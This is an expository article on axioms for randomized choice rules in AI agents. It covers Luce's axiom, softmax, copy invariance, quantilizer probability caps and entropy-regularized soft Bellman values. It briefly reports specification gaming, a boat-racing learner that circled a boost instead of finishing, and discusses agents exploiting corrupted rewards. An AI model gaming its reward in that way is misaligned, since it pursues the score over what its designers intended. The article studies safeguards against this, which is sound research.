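# Axioms for randomized choice rules in AI agents

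## Choice rules, menus and the axioms used to test them

A randomized choice rule is a function that takes the actions open to an agent and returns a probability for each. The agent then draws its action from those probabilities. Many AI systems act this way. A language model usually draws each next word from a distribution over its vocabulary, and a game-playing program in training sometimes tries a move that it rates below its best. The best-known rule is softmax, which makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. There are many others, and they differ in how the probabilities change when someone adds an option, removes one or lists the same option twice.

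Psychologists and economists worked on such rules long before AI researchers did, because people's choices also look random. The economist Strzalecki notes in *Stochastic Choice Theory* that people who face the same choice again, days or only minutes later, reverse themselves a substantial share of the time. Theory in this field starts from an axiom that the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. An axiom here is a condition on the choice probabilities, usually on how they may change from one set of options to another. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) dates doubts about Luce's axiom to the economist Gerard Debreu in 1960, and traces a large literature on alternative axioms back to that challenge.

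Luce wanted his axioms to describe how people choose. Someone building an agent can instead treat them as design requirements to adopt or reject. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) explicitly uses axioms this way, to constrain how an agent should choose.

### States, actions, values and policies

Most AI work on the subject borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. A state is the agent's situation, such as the position on a board or the text of a conversation so far. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The value of an action, often written Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on. Rewards far in the future usually count for less. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability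 of each action in each state.

The modeler decides what counts as one action. For a language model, it could be a single word or a whole reply. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) treats an entire policy as a single action, so one random draw determines how the agent behaves for a whole game.

### Why an agent would randomize

In the simplest case, an agent gains nothing by randomizing. If one action is worth 1 and another 0, a coin flip between them is worth 0.5 on average, and no mixture can beat the better action. Pitis points out that when the agent sees the full state, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Any reason to randomize must therefore come from something this simple case leaves out.

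One reason for an agent to randomize is exploration, since an agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest never finds out that it has underrated another. A second reason is that agents often see only part of the state. For example, a robot may have to turn left in one corridor and right in another when its camera shows the same image in both. If it always turns left, it never leaves the second corridor, but choosing a direction at random each time eventually gets it out of either one. Pitis cites a 1994 result by Singh and colleagues that, with partial observation, a fixed random policy can do strictly better than any fixed deterministic one.

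Randomness can also come from the people an agent learns from. Human demonstrators do different things in the same situation, and a faithful imitator has to reproduce that variation. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, suggests a distribution that weights each action by how likely a human is to perform it.

Finally, a designer may want the agent to stop short of maximizing its reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent whose reward signal is wrong in a few states. A maximizer chooses the state with the highest observed reward, which may well be one of those states. An agent that picks at random among the states with high observed reward may observe much less reward than the maximizer, but its true reward is often greater.

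### Choice rules on menus

A menu is the set of actions available in one decision, and p(x, A) is the probability that the agent takes action x when the menu is A. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) uses this notation. A choice rule is any function p whose probabilities add up to one on every menu and are zero for actions not on that menu.

A policy gives one distribution per state, over the actions available in that state. A choice rule also covers menus the agent has not faced, which most of the axioms require because they compare two menus. Menus change in practice, for example when an engineer connects a new tool, a safety filter removes some of the candidates, or a planner proposes the same plan in two wordings.

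The agent scores each action x with a number v(x), called its proxy value because designers can rarely write down everything they want. In one of Carey's examples, a learner trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners maximized its score by circling over a single boost and never completed the race. Carey models true performance as the explicit reward plus an implicit reward that the agent never sees.

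Most examples need only three actions, a, b and c, with proxy values 1, 0 and −1. With two actions, {a, b} would be the only menu with a real choice, so there would be no other such menu to compare it with.

### Four axioms

Luce's axiom goes by the name independence of irrelevant alternatives, or Luce's IIA. A choice rule satisfies it if the ratio of two actions' probabilities is the same in every menu that contains both:

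p(x, A) / p(y, A) = p(x, B) / p(y, B) whenever x and y belong to both A and B.

For example, if the agent picks a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4 from {a, b}, the odds of a to b are 3 to 2. They must still be 3 to 2 after c is added to the menu, as they are if the probabilities of a, b and c become 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20. Pitis considers this useful for engineering because a developer can add or remove actions without recalibrating the agent's relative preferences among the rest. The requirement is also easy to test by keeping two actions on the menu, varying the others and checking whether the ratio between the two probabilities changes.

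(Readers who know voting theory will have met another independence of irrelevant alternatives, Kenneth Arrow's. That one concerns deterministic choices, and the two are easy to confuse.)

Luce's own version of the axiom looks different. Let B be a smaller menu inside A, and let p(B, A) be the probability that the choice from A lands somewhere in B. Then

p(x, A) = p(x, B) × p(B, A) for every x in B.

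In the example, 0.48 = 0.6 × 0.8. Choosing from A amounts to first settling on B and then choosing within B, as in conditional probability. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* treats this kind of choice and conditional probability as formally equivalent. If every action has positive probability, the ratio and product forms are the same condition.

Regularity is a weaker demand. A choice rule is regular if adding an action to a menu never raises the probability of an action already there:

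p(x, A) ≤ p(x, B) whenever B is contained in A and x belongs to B.

If an agent chooses a from {a, b} with probability 0.6, adding c to the menu may lower that probability or leave it unchanged, but may not raise it to, say, 0.65. People violate this axiom. For example, adding a $5 medium soda between a $3 small and a $5.10 large makes the large look like a bargain and can raise its sales. If an agent had the same weakness, anyone able to add options to its menu could use a decoy to steer it toward an action of their choosing.

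For rules that give every action positive probability, Luce's IIA is strictly stronger than regularity. IIA implies regularity because, in the product form, p(B, A) is at most one, so p(x, A) cannot exceed p(x, B). Regularity does not imply IIA. Suppose a and b have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and adding c changes the probabilities of a, b and c to 0.58, 0.22 and 0.20. Both a and b lose probability, as regularity allows, but the odds of a against b rise from 3:2 to more than 5:2, which violates IIA.

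The proviso about positive probabilities matters because some rules narrow the menu before randomizing. For example, an agent might give a, b and c fixed weights of 3, 2 and 1, but remove b whenever c is present. It then picks a with probability 0.6 from {a, b} and 0.75 from {a, b, c}. Regularity fails even though the odds between surviving actions never change. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) studies such two-stage rules and finds that these failures come from a first stage that departs from utility maximization. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) shows that Luce's product form can hold even with zero probabilities, but only if the surviving actions are always the best ones under some fixed preference. No fixed preference fits the first stage in the example, because it keeps both a and b from {a, b}, which would make them equally good, but drops b and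 keeps a when c is added.

Monotonicity brings in the proxy values. A rule is monotone if better actions are likelier:

if v(x) > v(y), then p(x, A) > p(y, A) for every menu A that contains both.

Under strict monotonicity, an agent with v(a) = 1 and v(b) = 0 must pick a more often than b. Pitis uses this strict form. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) uses a weak form, which requires an action at least as good as another to be at least as likely. If b and c have different values but both get probability zero, the strict form fails, while the weak form can still hold. Both forms compare actions only within a single menu. They also rank actions by the proxy's values, so if the proxy overrates a harmful action, a monotone rule favors that action too.

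Copy invariance deals with duplicates. Let a′ be an exact copy of a, the same action under a second name. A rule is copy invariant if adding the copy splits a's probability and leaves every other probability alone:

p(a, A ∪ {a′}) = p(a′, A ∪ {a′}) = p(a, A) / 2, and p(y, A ∪ {a′}) = p(y, A) for every other action y.

*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) states the condition that when m copies of an option are added to a menu, the option and each copy get 1/(m + 1) of the option's original probability. For example, if a and b have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 in {a, b}, then adding one copy of a, called a′, gives a and a′ 0.3 each and leaves b at 0.4.

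Ahmmed and Tuhin gave a small routing model a bank customer's question about the interest rate and annual fee on a credit card. With four possible intents to choose from, the model gave the right one a probability of 0.91. When they added five rewordings of an unrelated option, "find an ATM", that probability fell to 0.17. They distinguish two causes of such failures. Extra copies take up probability simply by being on the menu, and a model that reads all the options together may also change the scores of the old options when new ones appear. Only the first cause belongs to the choice rule, so testing the rule by itself requires holding each action's value fixed while the menu changes.

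No rule that gives every action positive probability can satisfy all four axioms on menus with duplicates. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, adding the duplicate changes the odds of a against b from 3:2 to 3:4, which breaks Luce's IIA. The worse action b also becomes the most likely of the three, which breaks monotonicity. Merging duplicates into one action before applying the axioms removes both conflicts, but then somebody has to decide what counts as a duplicate, and rewordings like the ATM options show that this can be unclear.

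### A cap on how hard the agent optimizes

The four axioms are about consistency. None of them limits how far an agent may go in pursuit of a high proxy value, and for that a designer needs a point of comparison. A base distribution γ is a reference distribution over the actions on the menu, usually one that the designer thinks safe. Carey takes it from human demonstrations. (Reinforcement learning papers also write γ for the discount on later rewards, which is unrelated.)

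Bounded optimization then means that the rule obeys a probability cap:

p(x) ≤ γ(x) / q for every action x on the menu, with q a fixed number above 0 and at most 1.

No action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A designer with a flawed proxy value does not know which actions the proxy overrates, but may have good reason to think that people rarely take the disastrous ones. The cap limits the agent's expected harm to at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever harm each action does and however flawed the proxy is.

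The cap limits each action's probability to its base probability divided by q. It became a safety proposal through Taylor's quantilizers, rules that sample from the top fraction q of a base distribution. Suppose the base distribution comes from human operators who take some ruinous action once in 10,000 decisions, and q is 0.01. The agent then takes that action at most once in 100 decisions, even if the proxy ranks it first, where a maximizer would take it every time. The cap also rules out any action with zero probability in the base distribution. The cap loosens as q shrinks and is tightest at q = 1, where no probability can exceed its base value. Since both sets of probabilities add up to one, the agent then copies the base distribution.

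### Three tests for any rule

The actions a, b and c, with their values of 1, 0 and −1, allow a quick comparison of very different rules.

1. Start from {a, b} and add the worse action c. If the ratio of p(a) to p(b) changes, the rule violates Luce's IIA. If either probability goes up, it violates regularity.
2. Start from {a, b} and add a′, an exact copy of a. Under copy invariance b keeps its probability, and a and a′ share equally what a had before.
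3. Choose a base distribution and a q, and check whether the rule obeys the probability cap.

Monotonicity does not require a separate test, since the order of the probabilities is visible in every menu. The first two tests can show that a rule violates an axiom, but not that it satisfies one. A single changed ratio shows that a rule violates Luce's IIA, but an unchanged ratio could be a coincidence. Showing that the axiom holds for all menus and values requires an argument from the rule's formula.

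The third test is meaningful only if q is fixed beforehand and is larger than the smallest base probability. On a menu with finitely many actions, all with positive base probability, every rule satisfies the inequality for some q. With a uniform base over a, b and c, for instance, a q of 1/3 puts the cap at 1, so every rule passes, including outright maximization. At q = 1/2 the cap is 2/3, which excludes some rules. The inequality must also hold whatever the proxy values turn out to be, because the cap is meant to protect against errors in those values.

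## Luce's axiom and the softmax rule

Luce's 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior* contains a theorem about rules that satisfy his axiom and never give an action zero probability. Any such rule must work by weights. Each action x has a positive number w(x), the same on every menu, and its probability is its share of the total:

p(x, A) = w(x) / Σ w(y), where the sum runs over every action y in A.

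To find the weights, we choose any action r as a reference and define w(x) as the odds of x against r when the menu contains only those two. If the agent picks x three times as often as r, then w(x) is 3. The reference action itself has weight 1. If we add r to any menu A, then by IIA the odds against r are still w(x) for x and w(y) for y, so the odds of x against y are w(x)/w(y) for any x and y in A. Removing r doesn't change these odds, also by IIA. The probabilities on A are therefore proportional to the weights, and since they must add up to one, the formula follows. A different reference action would multiply every weight by the same factor, which cancels in the formula.

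*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* proves that, under Luce's axiom, positive probabilities on menus of two guarantee positive probabilities on larger menus. Suppose x has positive probability against any single rival but probability zero on a larger menu A. In Luce's product form, p(x, A) is the probability of picking x from {x, y} times the probability that the choice from A is x or y. The first factor is positive, so the second must be zero, and y also has probability zero on A. This holds for every other y in A, so every option has probability zero, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to one.

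### From weights to exponentials

Luce's axiom does not require the weights w(x) to depend on the options' values in any particular way. The weights could be the values themselves, their squares, or numbers unrelated to value. Breitmoser (2018), in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit*, therefore objects to the common statement that IIA and the logit rule are equivalent. We can always define v(x) as the logarithm of w(x) and call the result a softmax rule, but we can equally define v(x) as the square root of w(x), which makes the weights squared values. An AI agent's values are already given by a reward model or a planner, so its choice rule is softmax only if the weights are exponential in those values.

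That takes a further assumption, which Pitis builds into the axiom: the odds of one action against another depend only on the difference between their values. Values of this kind have no natural zero, so adding 10 to all of them should change nothing. Write ψ(d) for the odds of an action against one that is worse by d. With three actions on the menu, the odds have to fit together:

p(a)/p(b) × p(b)/p(c) = p(a)/p(c).

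If a beats b by d₁ and b beats c by d₂, then a beats c by d₁ + d₂, and so

ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

This is a form of Cauchy's functional equation. It makes ψ(2) the square of ψ(1), ψ(3) the cube and ψ(1/2) the square root, and in the same way it settles ψ for every fraction. Monotonicity fills in the numbers between the fractions, since ψ has to rise steadily. Writing ψ(1) as exp(β) gives ψ(d) = exp(βd) for every d, and β is positive because better actions are likelier. The weights are then

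w(x) = exp(β × v(x)),

up to the common factor. Pitis notes that Luce used the same argument in 1959 and credited the technical proof to Adams and Messick.

The argument needs at least three actions. With only a and b, the sole constraint is that the odds of b against a are the inverse of the odds of a against b. Many rules meet it, including one that computes the better action's probability from a normal distribution. Suppose a rule for pairs gives odds of 3 for a value gap of 1 and odds of 5 for a gap of 2. This rule satisfies the constraint on pairs. But on the menu {a, b, c}, with values 1, 0 and −1, IIA requires odds of 3 for a against b and 3 for b against c, and hence 9 for a against c, while the rule gives 5 for the pair {a, c}. The argument also needs the rule to cover every combination of values. If the values could only be 1, 0 and −1, the equation would not constrain the odds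 for a gap of one half.

Breitmoser splits the assumption about differences into three smaller ones, which say that adding a constant to every value, the labels of the actions, and the values of third options must not matter. If labels do matter, each weight becomes exp(β × v(x) + k(x)), where k(x) is a bonus for, say, being listed first. In Breitmoser's review of experiments with people, IIA and invariance to added constants hold up fairly well outside experiments designed around similar options. People routinely violate the other two conditions by responding to the order, color and position of the options, and to the range of payoffs.

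An engineer can rule out label effects by giving the rule only the scores. The condition on third options is easier to break by accident. Suppose the software rescales each menu's scores to run from 0 to 1 before applying softmax, with β set so that a beats b by 3 to 1 on {a, b}. Adding a lower-scoring option c moves b's rescaled score from 0 to 0.5, and the odds of a against b drop to about 1.7. The probability of b rises from 0.25 to 0.30, so c acts as a decoy and the rescaling violates regularity as well as IIA. Contextual logit, Breitmoser's preferred model for human data, also divides by the range of the values. It takes the range over everything available in the context, not just the current menu, so the odds stay constant from menu to menu.

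### Arrow's condition and the weak axiom

In 1977 Luce described the axiom as a "canon of probabilistic rationality" and as a probabilistic version of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. This has caused some confusion, because Arrow's name is attached to two different conditions.

The more famous condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives belongs to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which is about procedures that turn many people's rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states that if every voter ranks x against y the same way in two situations, the collective ranking of x against y must also be the same in both, even if the voters' other preferences change. Suppose three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, and then change to BAC, CAB and BCA. Both times the first voter prefers A to C and the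 other two prefer C to A, so the collective ranking of A against C must stay the same. Arrow's condition compares different preferences over the same candidates, whereas Luce's axiom compares choices from different menus under the same preferences.

Arrow added to the confusion by illustrating his independence condition with a candidate who dies after the polling. The death is most naturally read as shortening the menu while leaving everyone's preferences unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken one condition for another, but others have disputed this.

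For a single randomizing agent, the closest equivalent of this condition would be that the odds of a against b stay the same when the value of c changes and the menu doesn't. Softmax satisfies this too, but Luce's IIA doesn't imply it. If an agent's β fell equally on all menus whenever c became more valuable, its odds of a against b would still be the same on every menu, as Luce's IIA requires, but they could change with the value of c.

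The condition that does resemble Luce's is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which Arrow put forward in set form in 1948 and 1959. It applies to deterministic rules that return a set of acceptable actions for each menu. If a menu A is reduced to a smaller menu B that still contains at least one action acceptable on A, the axiom requires the acceptable actions on B to be exactly those acceptable on A that remain. When only one action is ever acceptable, this means that removing unchosen actions never changes the choice.

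*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* works out the relation exactly. A random choice rule satisfies Luce's Choice Axiom, the product form, if and only if two things hold:

- The set of actions with positive probability obeys the weak axiom, so it consists of the best actions under some fixed preference.
- The probabilities obey Rényi's conditioning axiom: p(x, B) = p(x, A) / p(B, A) for every x in B that has positive probability on A.

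Rényi's axiom is the ordinary rule for conditional probability. The probabilities on a smaller menu B are the probabilities its actions had on the larger menu, scaled up to sum to one. This implies the weak axiom, because an action in B that had zero probability on the larger menu still has zero probability after scaling. The weak axiom does not imply Rényi's axiom. A rule that gives every action on every menu some chance satisfies the weak axiom trivially, because every action counts as acceptable, even if the odds between two actions change from menu to menu.

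For softmax, then, the deterministic half of the result adds nothing, and all the content is in the conditioning. At the other extreme, an agent that always maximizes and breaks ties evenly also satisfies the Choice Axiom. The paper obtains such rules as the limit of a noisy rule when the noise vanishes. Luce's axiom therefore cannot by itself prevent an agent from maximizing its proxy value as hard as it can.

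### Softmax on the test menus

If β is ln 3, about 1.1, each additional unit of value triples an action's weight. Actions a, b and c, with values 1, 0 and −1, then have weights 3, 1 and 1/3.

| Menu | a | a′ | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0.75 | | 0.25 | |
| {a, b, c} | 0.692 | | 0.231 | 0.077 |
| {a, a′, b} | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.143 | |

Adding c lowers both of the other probabilities, which is consistent with regularity, and leaves their ratio at 3, as Luce's IIA requires. Options with higher values have higher probabilities on every menu, so the rule is also monotone.

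The softmax rule fails the duplicate test. Copy invariance requires b to keep its probability of 0.25 when a′, a copy of a, is added. Instead, b falls to 0.143, while the combined probability of a and its copy rises from a's original 0.75 to 0.857. Debreu raised this objection to Luce in 1960, and it is now usually illustrated with a red bus and a blue bus. An agent that can phrase one plan in several ways gives that plan more probability with each new phrasing, even if the plan is bad.

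Softmax also violates the probability cap. With a uniform base over a, b and c and q = 1/2, no action may have probability above 2/3, but a has 0.692. The excess is small here, but softmax would pick a almost every time if the proxy valued it at 10. A cap can be guaranteed only if the values are limited. If they all lie within a range of width R, no weight can exceed the average weight by more than a factor of exp(βR), so no action can be more than exp(βR) times as likely as under uniform choice, and the cap holds with q = exp(−βR). At βR = 5, an action can still be up to 148 times as likely as under uniform choice, which is itself a poor standard of safety when most of the menu is bad.

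### What constant odds are good for

The modularity that Pitis values in IIA comes from the weights. An engineer who connects a new tool to the agent has to set only one new weight, and the existing ratios don't change. A safety filter can also remove actions without changing those ratios. If it rejects an action the agent has drawn, and the agent redraws until one passes, the result has the same distribution as softmax over the permitted actions alone. For example, dropping c from the second row of the table and rescaling 0.692 and 0.231 to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25 again.

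IIA also makes testing easier. Ten actions form 1,013 menus of two or more. If IIA holds, measuring the odds of nine actions against the tenth is enough to predict the choice probabilities on all of them. In practice, an auditor sees only the menus that happened to come up, which seldom include every pair and never include every menu. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) gives conditions for Luce's rule that apply to any collection of menus and allow for zero probabilities.

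All this assumes that the scores of the old actions don't change when new ones are added, which may not hold for a model that reads the whole menu at once. IIA also preserves only the ratios between the old actions' probabilities, so the probabilities themselves fall with each new action.

### Only β times the scale shows

Multiplying every value by 100 and dividing β by 100 leaves every softmax probability unchanged. We can therefore infer only the product of β and the scale of the values from an agent's choices, as Pitis points out. An agent with values 1, 0 and −1 and a β of 1.1 behaves exactly like one with values 100, 0 and −100 and a β of 0.011. However many choices we observe, we can't tell whether an agent has strong preferences but chooses carelessly, or has weak preferences and chooses carefully. We also can't tell where zero lies, because adding a constant to all values leaves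 the probabilities unchanged. An agent that rates every option on the menu as terrible can therefore behave just like one that rates them all as excellent.

Pitis concludes that tuning β and the reward scale separately is wasted effort, since one search over their product covers every case. Because only the product matters, a limit on β works as a safety limit only if the reward scale is fixed. If retraining a reward model doubles the gaps between its scores, the same β squares the odds, so a preference of 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1.

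### The cost of never ruling anything out

Softmax gives every action some probability, however bad the action is. This hardly matters to people who fit such rules to data. Breitmoser repeats McFadden's remark that no data set can distinguish an event of zero probability from a very rare one. But it can matter for an agent that acts on its probabilities, because when there are many very rare events, at least one of them can be likely to happen.

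Suppose a menu has one good action and 1,000 bad ones, and β times the gap in value between the good action and each bad one is 5. Against any single bad action the good one wins 99.3% of the time, since its weight is exp(5), about 148, to the other's 1. On the full menu its probability is

148 / (148 + 1,000) ≈ 0.13.

The agent does something bad 87% of the time, although each bad action has a probability below one in a thousand. This violates none of the axioms. Adding each bad action left the ratios between the other actions' probabilities unchanged, as IIA requires. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* calls the requirement that every action have positive probability "unduly restrictive", because it may let an agent choose dominated actions.

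Raising β can offset a large number of bad actions, but this gets harder when the actions are long sequences. With n equally bad actions, the good one has probability 1 / (1 + n × exp(−β × gap)), so β only has to grow with the logarithm of n. A β × gap of 11.5 gives the good action a probability of 99% against 1,000 bad actions, and 18.4 does the same against a million. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows so many 100-word texts that the logarithm of their number is about 1,080, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

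A larger β also makes the agent follow its proxy more closely. Pitis proves that the agent's expected return never falls as β rises, but this is the return the agent optimizes, which can differ from the true return. In the same menu, the good action has value 1 and the bad ones have value 0. If the proxy wrongly rates one bad action at 1.2, the agent picks that action 26% of the time at β = 5 and 91% of the time at β = 11.5, the setting that was supposed to make it reliable. At the higher setting the agent almost never picks the other 999 bad actions, but that is a good trade only if the overrated action is no worse than they are. The higher setting also removes most of the exploration and variety that may have been the reason for randomizing.

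The other reply is to filter the menu first and apply softmax to the remaining actions. The agent can still satisfy Luce's Choice Axiom this way. If the designer permanently sorts all actions into permitted and forbidden, and the agent considers forbidden ones only when the menu offers nothing else, the remaining actions are always the best under a fixed preference with two levels, and the axiom holds. (A designer would presumably want to make sure that a permitted action, such as doing nothing, is always available.) However, the rule no longer gives every action positive probability, and strict monotonicity fails among the forbidden ones. The axiom can also fail if the filter compares actions with the rest of the menu. For example, if the filter keeps only the ten best actions, it can keep two actions on one menu but drop one of them on a larger menu, which changes the odds between them.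 Cut-off rules of this kind are common in language models.

A fixed filter is the better of the two replies when someone can write one, because it does not rely on the proxy being right. But safety then depends on the filter's list instead of the choice rule, and with this many bad actions the list has to be nearly complete. If it misses 5% of them, 50 remain on the menu, and at β × gap = 5 the agent still does something bad a quarter of the time.

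## Softmax over many steps and the bonus for having options

Most agents choose many times, and what they do now affects which menus they face later. To compare two actions, an agent has to value the menus they lead to. Luce's axiom determines how a softmax agent randomizes within a menu, but it doesn't determine the menu's value.

In expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from axioms in the 1940s, a gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Under its central axiom, independence, if x is better than y, then a gamble that gives x with some probability and otherwise z is better than the same gamble with y in place of x. If we treat a softmax choice as a gamble, a menu is worth the probability-weighted average value of its actions. With β = ln 3 and values of 1, 0 and −1 for a, b and c, the menu {a} is worth 1,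 {a, b} is worth 0.75 and {a, b, c} is worth 0.62. Each added option lowers the menu's value because the agent will sometimes pick it.

Entropy-regularized agents, which are common in reinforcement learning, add a bonus of (1/β) × H(π) at every choice, where H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, from zero when one action is certain to log n when n actions are equally likely. With the bonus, the same three menus are worth 1, 1.26 and 1.33. The agent now values a menu above the best action on it, which is impossible when a menu's value is an average of its actions' values, so the bonus conflicts with independence.

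### The soft Bellman equation

Over many steps, the bonus leads to a pair of equations known together as the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β × Q(s, a)), where the sum runs over the actions a available in s,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + δ(s, a) × E[V(s′)].

V(s) is the value of state s before the agent chooses an action, and Q(s, a) is again the value of action a. R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and E averages over the possible next states s′. The discount factor δ, which reinforcement learning papers usually write as γ, sets how much the future counts. In the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a), and the soft version approaches this as β grows.

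The logarithm in the first line already includes the bonus. Under softmax, log π(a) equals β × Q(s, a) minus the logarithm of the total weight. Averaging this over the agent's choices and rearranging gives V(s) = Σ π(a) Q(s, a) + (1/β) H(π). Softmax is also the policy that maximizes this sum.

### Chance and choice

Pitis tries to reconcile the bonus with expected utility by separating two kinds of randomness. The environment determines the outcome at a chance node, while the agent picks at a choice node and could have picked differently if its estimates had changed. Pitis therefore applies the independence axiom only to chance nodes.

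The premises about chance concern deterministic plans, in which all the randomness comes from the environment. Preferences over lotteries between such plans satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They must also be dynamically consistent, which means that if two plans start with the same action, the agent ranks them by how it ranks what follows. These two premises give the second line of the soft Bellman equation for deterministic plans. Pitis then assumes that the line still holds when the agent will randomize in the next state.

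The premises about choice come in pairs, one for the policy and one for the value. The policy premises are monotonicity and Luce's IIA, in the form that produces softmax in a single decision. The first value premise is that improving an action never lowers the value of the menu. The second is new, and Pitis calls it Value IIA. It requires an action's probability to depend only on how much value the menu would lose without that action, through the same function for every menu.

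The proof has three steps. The first is the derivation of softmax from Luce's axiom. For the second, write f(p) for the value lost when an action with probability p disappears. The menu {a, b} is worth v(a) + f(π(b)), and equally v(b) + f(π(a)), so

f(π(a)) − f(π(b)) = v(a) − v(b) = (1/β) log(π(a) / π(b)).

A third action supplies another equation, because starting from a and adding b and then c must give the same total as adding c and then b. Only one function satisfies both equations:

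f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p).

Any other candidate would differ from this one by a function that is zero at p = 0. Pitis shows that if this difference had a positive maximum, the three-action equation would make the maximum recur at smaller and smaller probabilities, down to zero, which is a contradiction. The same argument excludes a negative minimum. Adding up f as the menu grows one action at a time gives the logarithm in the first line of the soft Bellman equation. The third step substitutes this value into the second line.

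### What Value IIA contributes

Value IIA prevents an agent from choosing by softmax while valuing its menus by plain averages. If all actions are equally good, removing one leaves the average unchanged, whether its probability was 1/2 or 1/8, so the loss in value cannot determine the probability. Ordinary maximization satisfies Value IIA except when there are ties. Pitis excludes maximization through strict monotonicity, since a maximizer gives all inferior actions the same probability, zero.

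Pitis acknowledges that Value IIA "carries much of the normative weight" in the theorem, and offers a replacement that some readers may find more natural. The replacement requires that when an action's value rises by a tiny amount, the menu's value rises by that amount times the action's probability. Given the other assumptions, this is equivalent to the pair of value axioms.

The axiom about improving an action also implies that a larger menu is never worth less than a smaller one, so the preference for options is partly a premise. Pitis defines removing an action as letting its value fall to minus infinity. Having an action too bad ever to be chosen therefore doesn't lower the menu's value, which rules out any penalty for the menu's size. The argument shows what form the bonus must take if the agent values being able to choose. Pitis acknowledges that it does not explain why choice is valuable,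 and calls choosing between the soft and ordinary equations a design decision.

### How β affects value and return

The bonus can make the value infinite. Pitis gives an example with one state and two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 10 and has a discount factor of 0.5. The risky action gives −25 and has a discount factor of 2, so it doubles the weight of everything that follows. Without the bonus, it is best to always take the safe action, which makes the state worth 20 and the risky action only −25 + 2 × 20 = 15. But the entropy bonus raises the value of the state, and the risky action's value rises by twice as much. If β is below about 0.382, each update raises the state's value further and the equation has no finite solution. At the threshold, the agent takes the risky action a third of the time.

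Pitis rules out this problem with an axiom requiring that the far future eventually stop mattering under every policy. The example violates this axiom because an agent that always takes the risky action gives each step twice the weight of the one before. When discount factors are below 1, as in most applications, the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution.

In that ordinary case, a higher β also never lowers the agent's return, counted without the bonus. When the bonus is weighted for a given β, the best policy for that β scores at least as well as the best policy for any other. For a high and a low β, both comparisons can hold only if the low-β policy has at least as much entropy. The high-β policy therefore gets no more bonus, so it can score at least as well at its own β only if its return is at least as high. Its return falls short of the highest possible return by at most log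 n / (β(1 − δ)) for n actions and a constant discount factor δ. This bound can be weak. With eight actions, β = 1 and δ = 0.99, it is 208 units of reward.

### Two other routes to softmax

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, start from an agent that chooses its probabilities directly. It maximizes

Σ [v(x) p(x) − c(p(x))],

where c is a convex cost that depends only on the probability. They call this additive perturbed utility. The cost may stand for the effort of avoiding mistakes. The same formula also describes an agent that is unsure of its true payoffs and randomizes to guard against the worst case. The cost (1/β) p log p gives softmax, and Luce's IIA allows no essentially different cost.

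Other costs satisfy regularity but violate IIA. With a cost of −log p, an action worth 1 is 1.62 times as likely to be chosen as a single rival worth 0. With ten such rivals, it is only 1.10 times as likely to be chosen as each of them, so the agent discriminates less between actions as the menu grows.

In Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), the agent doesn't know the values of its actions but can pay to learn about them. The cost is proportional to how much the information reduces its uncertainty, measured by entropy. If 1/β is the price per unit, the best strategy picks action x with probability proportional to

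p₀(x) × exp(β × v(x)),

where p₀(x) is the overall probability of choosing x, averaged over everything the agent might learn. (KL-penalized policies have the same form, with a base distribution in place of p₀.) If all the actions look alike beforehand, p₀ is uniform and the rule is softmax.

When the agent knows in advance that two actions are duplicates, it treats them as one. They share the original's probability, in any proportion, and the other actions keep theirs. But regularity can fail, meaning that adding an action can make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Suppose one action yields 0 in a likely state and 1 in an unlikely state, and another yields 0.5 in both. The agent may take the second action without investigating the state. Adding a third action, with a large gain in one state and an equally large loss in the other, makes investigating worthwhile. The agent will then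 sometimes learn that the unlikely state holds and take the first action, which it never chose before.

The two routes also give a menu different values. Additive perturbed utility with the entropy cost gives the soft Bellman value. When n actions look alike beforehand, Matějka and McKay's formula gives, for each possible set of values, the soft Bellman value minus (1/β) log n. Subtracting this term cancels the whole bonus for n equally good actions, but it doesn't affect the choice probabilities, because the term is the same for every action on the menu. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that we therefore can't tell from one-step choices whether an agent prefers larger menus. To find out, we have to watch it choose between menus.

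### Eight copies of a worse action

Suppose β is 1 and an agent has to choose between two doors. The first leads to a single action worth 1, and the second leads to eight exact copies of an action worth 0.5. Under the soft Bellman equation, the first door has a value of 1 and the second has a value of 0.5 + ln 8 ≈ 2.58. Without discounting, the agent takes the second door 83% of the time, although nothing behind it is worth more than 0.5.

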